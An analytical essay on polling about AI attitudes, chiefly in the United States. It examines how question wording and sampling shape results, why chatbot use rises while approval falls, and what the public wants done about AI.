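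The lack of a middle answer in the ABC poll may not explain the whole difference. If everyone who took a side in Pew's survey took the same side in the ABC poll, about nine in ten people in Pew's middle group (33 of 37 percentage points) would have to call AI good for society to reach 42% positive. It seems more likely that some people feel more concerned than excited and still think AI does more good than harm. For instance, a nurse might worry a great deal about her job but expect AI to help cure diseases.

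In Brazil, too, high concern about AI does not mean a negative overall judgment of it. Brazilians were among the most concerned in Pew's 2025 surveys of 25 countries. Yet they were also among the most likely to expect AI to make society better in a 2026 survey of 15 countries by the research firm Public First (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans and Canadians were the most negative in that survey.

Wording matters as much for extreme risks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. People can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely, so the 73% don't necessarily all expect one.

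Pew also changed its wording. In 2021 it gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). The change in wording may account for a little of the change since then.

### Random samples and volunteers

Roser compared five US surveys, and in all of them more people were negative than positive about AI. The comparison included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster chooses people at random. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while Pew and Ipsos use standing online panels whose members they recruit at random, mostly by post.

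Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and some members answer carelessly or dishonestly. Roser gives the example of a question about whether the Holocaust is a myth. In an opt-in poll, one in five young Americans (those under 30) said it is, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its randomly selected panel. Pollsters can weight volunteers to match the population in age or party, but the volunteers may still be more comfortable with computers than most people.

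YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers and has conducted many polls for CBS News, so both organisations' findings are better guides to the general direction of opinion than to exact percentages. Random samples have errors too. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference small enough to be chance.

### What people want done about AI

Most Americans want slower development and more control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow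 development but not stop it.

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents did not have to give up any product they use, so these figures are weak evidence of how much inconvenience they would accept.

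A person can hold any of these views and still use AI, just as a driver can want lower speed limits and still drive to work every day. The ABC poll also found that about two thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres in the country, and more oppose them in their own communities.

### Experience goes with acceptance

People with more experience of AI tend to accept it more, which makes the national trend even odder. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, the correlation between people's general experience of AI and their acceptance of its uses was 0.22, so experience accounts for only about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people (0.22²).

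The link is stronger for particular uses. The correlation between having experienced a use and finding it acceptable was 0.34 for a typical personal use and 0.21 for a typical organisational use, such as an AI that handles customer service. People choose most personal uses, so the higher figure may partly reflect that those who already approve are more likely to try them. The 0.21 is harder to explain this way because customers often have no choice about using an automated helpline, although a manager who chose to buy the system would also count as experienced.

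People with experience of a use also saw it as more beneficial, less risky, less dishonest and less unnatural. On average, the five perceived qualities accounted for 43.9% of the link between experience and acceptance, with a plausible range of 30% to 58%. This calculation assumes that experience changes how people perceive and judge a use, rather than approval leading them to try AI.

Even if experience does make people more accepting, national opinion can worsen as use spreads. Suppose that 50% of chatbot users and 30% of non-users approve of AI when a third of adults use chatbots. Later, half of adults use them, but approval has dropped by 10 points in both groups:

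earlier: (0.33 × 50) + (0.67 × 30) ≈ 37%

later: (0.49 × 40) + (0.51 × 20) ≈ 30%

Users are still 20 points more favourable than non-users, yet overall approval has fallen by 7 points. The growth in use alone would have raised approval by only about 3 points, so a modest nationwide decline in approval is enough to hide that effect.

Approval among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind. The first people to use chatbots were probably the most enthusiastic, so average approval among users falls as less enthusiastic people join them. If these newcomers were the most enthusiastic of the non-users, average approval among the remaining non-users falls too.

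Young Americans show how much group averages can differ from the individual pattern. AP-NORC has found that young adults lead in adopting AI, but they are also the most likely to expect it to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This reverses the pattern Pew described across countries in 2025, when the young were among the more enthusiastic groups. Young people who use AI a lot may still like it better than young people who don't, while both groups worry more than older people.

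### Private benefits and shared costs

One explanation is that the user gets the benefit of AI while everyone shares the harm. A student who gives up chatbots loses an hour each evening, but giving them up doesn't save anyone's job or stop any data centres. She may also fall behind if her classmates keep using them. She can therefore use AI every day and still wish it had never spread.

Rainie and Anderson's poll fits this account. Most people were generally positive about their own use, saying, for example, that AI had helped them learn new things. But 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. When they had to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% that it will help us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine tasks. Probably fewer than 64% had this fear before they were asked,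 because the first statement includes the premise that AI will replace people in most tasks and the poll offered no middle answer.

The ABC poll tests the explanation more directly, because the same people answered about themselves and about society. Half said AI is good for them personally, and 42% said it is good for society. So at least 8% of Americans must think AI is good for them but not for society. The share could be much larger, but the published totals don't show how many people gave both answers.

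Quinnipiac's result counts somewhat against the explanation. Quinnipiac asked about good and harm in people's day-to-day lives, and the answers were almost as negative as those about society in other polls. Many Americans evidently don't see AI as a net benefit to themselves.

### Use that people do not choose

People use some AI because it comes with a product or a job. Southern reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew also found that people use smartwatches and smart speakers with AI features without thinking of them as AI. Few customers ask for customer service without human involvement, but it was one of the most familiar of the 100 applications in the study by Eriksson and colleagues.

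This kind of growth in use is not evidence of approval. A person who reads an AI summary because it fills the top of the screen has not decided in favour of it, much as a family living near a power station has not chosen its risk.

But imposed use can't explain most of the growth in chatbot use, because people generally have to open a chatbot themselves. The share of workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 16% to 21% between 2024 and 2026, a much smaller increase than in chatbot use among all adults. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without a job, who have no employer to require it, use a language model every week. Avoiding chatbots also seems fairly easy. Of the adults who don't use them, 60% told Pew that they aren't interested.

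### Jobs, distrust and bad news

Fear for jobs could both increase use and lower approval. An accountant who expects AI to replace slower colleagues has reason to learn it and to resent it. In the ABC poll, 65% of respondents saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, as did majorities in every age, party and income group. Yet worry about jobs has been rising while Pew's measure of general concern has been flat since 2023. Job fears may have replaced other worries, or may have grown mainly among people who were already concerned.

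Distrust is also widespread. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a summary of Pew's survey, reports that 67% lack confidence in government oversight of AI and 59% doubt that companies will develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

Distrust helps explain why people who use AI still want outside controls on it. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes without believing that its maker would put safety before profit. These measurements were each taken only once, so they don't show whether distrust grew as approval fell. But distrust is still a plausible cause of low approval, because confidence in institutions strongly predicted acceptance in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues.

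After the launch of ChatGPT, moral language about AI rose sharply in American headlines, and public concern jumped in the same period. News of harm may therefore have contributed to the jump. But the launch also gave millions of people their first look at what AI could do, and they may have drawn their own conclusions. More recent news seems to have had less effect. Quinnipiac's September poll followed prominent warnings about AI agents escaping human control, but the share of people expecting more harm than good was about the same as in March. This may be because people who were already worried had little room to become more so.

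### Liking a use and disliking AI

People may also use the kinds of AI they accept but think of other kinds when a pollster asks about "AI". In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the uses people had more experience with also tended to be more acceptable, with a correlation of about 0.7. Drafting office emails, for example, was both common and popular. Most participants had little or no experience with most of the 100 uses, so when people answer a general question about AI, they are judging many uses they know only by reputation.

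Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance and use may reinforce each other, because people take up uses they find acceptable and then find them more acceptable with experience. People could come to think better of email assistants in this way without changing their views of AI weapons, AI judges, or the companies behind them.

People increasingly ask chatbots about their own health, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), but many are uncomfortable with AI in healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) and found them generally open to AI in a range of administrative and medical tasks if a human reviews its work. Translating for patients was the most popular task and deciding on insurance claims the least. But in response to a less detailed question about healthcare tasks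 such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Patients can ignore a chatbot's answer about a symptom more easily than they can avoid AI that their hospital relies on.

Describing a specific use of AI doesn't always make people view it more favorably. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports reactions to seven cases in which people find out that AI was involved in something such as a speech, a song or a news article. All seven reactions were more negative than positive, although many people had no opinion. In these cases someone else had used the AI, and the audience might feel deceived. The explanation therefore works best for uses people choose for their own convenience.

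### Accepting AI while seeing its risks

Most of these explanations assume that people can worry about AI and still use it. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of Chinese adults, found that worry and acceptance can even rise together. The study used household interviews, which also reached people who are offline, across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Participants rated the acceptability of eleven AI applications from 1 to 7, as well as AI's benefits and risks in general. They rated household robots most acceptable (5.66) and virtual companions least acceptable (3.96).

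*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that people who saw more benefit in AI were much more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.49). People who saw more risk were also very slightly more accepting (0.11). The link with risk remained after the researchers accounted for perceived benefit, trust and knowledge of AI, but its coefficient was 0.055, compared with 0.300 for benefit.

The researchers call this pattern "vigilant trust", meaning that people are open to AI but stay alert to what could go wrong. They divided trust in automated technology into four parts: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, well-intentioned and principled. People who were generally readier to trust it saw both more benefit and more risk. Only the belief that it is well-intentioned was associated with seeing less risk.

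*Beyond Risk Reduction* offers three explanations for the link between risk and acceptance. People who take an interest in AI may learn about its dangers as well as its uses. Large expected benefits may outweigh risks that people fully recognise. Risk may also seem a normal part of progress in a country where the government promotes AI and people expect it to keep order. The survey data can't show which of these explanations hold.

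The positive link may also arise partly because some people choose high numbers on every scale. The main analysis excluded the 3,677 of 10,294 respondents (36%) who answered "do not know" on key questions. These people may have been wary of AI because they knew little about it. For the least familiar applications, perceived risk made no significant difference to acceptance. The researchers had no direct measure of vigilant trust, so they inferred it from the pattern of answers.

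Risk was a weak predictor in the Dutch study of health chatbots by Beets and colleagues, as well as in China. If people decide whether to use AI mainly by what they hope to get from it, concern can rise long before use falls. However, the Chinese study can't explain why American approval is low, because its participants were fairly positive about AI on average.

### What attitudes predict

People's opinions of AI in general are a poor guide to whether they will use a chatbot. In Pew's 2026 figures, only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society, but 49% use chatbots. Even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, about two thirds of users (33 ÷ 49 ≈ 67%) would not expect a positive effect.

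Many users also have doubts about their own use of AI. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 51% of users said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% felt they were cheating at times, and 22% had felt manipulated. They kept using AI, perhaps because it helps immediately while any loss of skill comes slowly.

Attitudes should predict behaviour better when people are asked about that specific behaviour. Few Americans like the idea of AI deciding how people vote, and in the AP-NORC poll only 10% had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for, compared with 21% for learning about a candidate or an issue. Moral conviction also seems to predict behaviour better than unease does, since people who saw AI as a moral issue used it less in a task more than a year later.

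General disapproval of AI may affect what people do as citizens more than what they do as users. Someone who dislikes what AI does to society gains little by giving up a chatbot, but can vote for a candidate who promises regulation or speak against a data centre at a planning meeting. A company could therefore gain users even as the public votes to restrict it. The polls measure how many people support such restrictions, not how many would act on that support.
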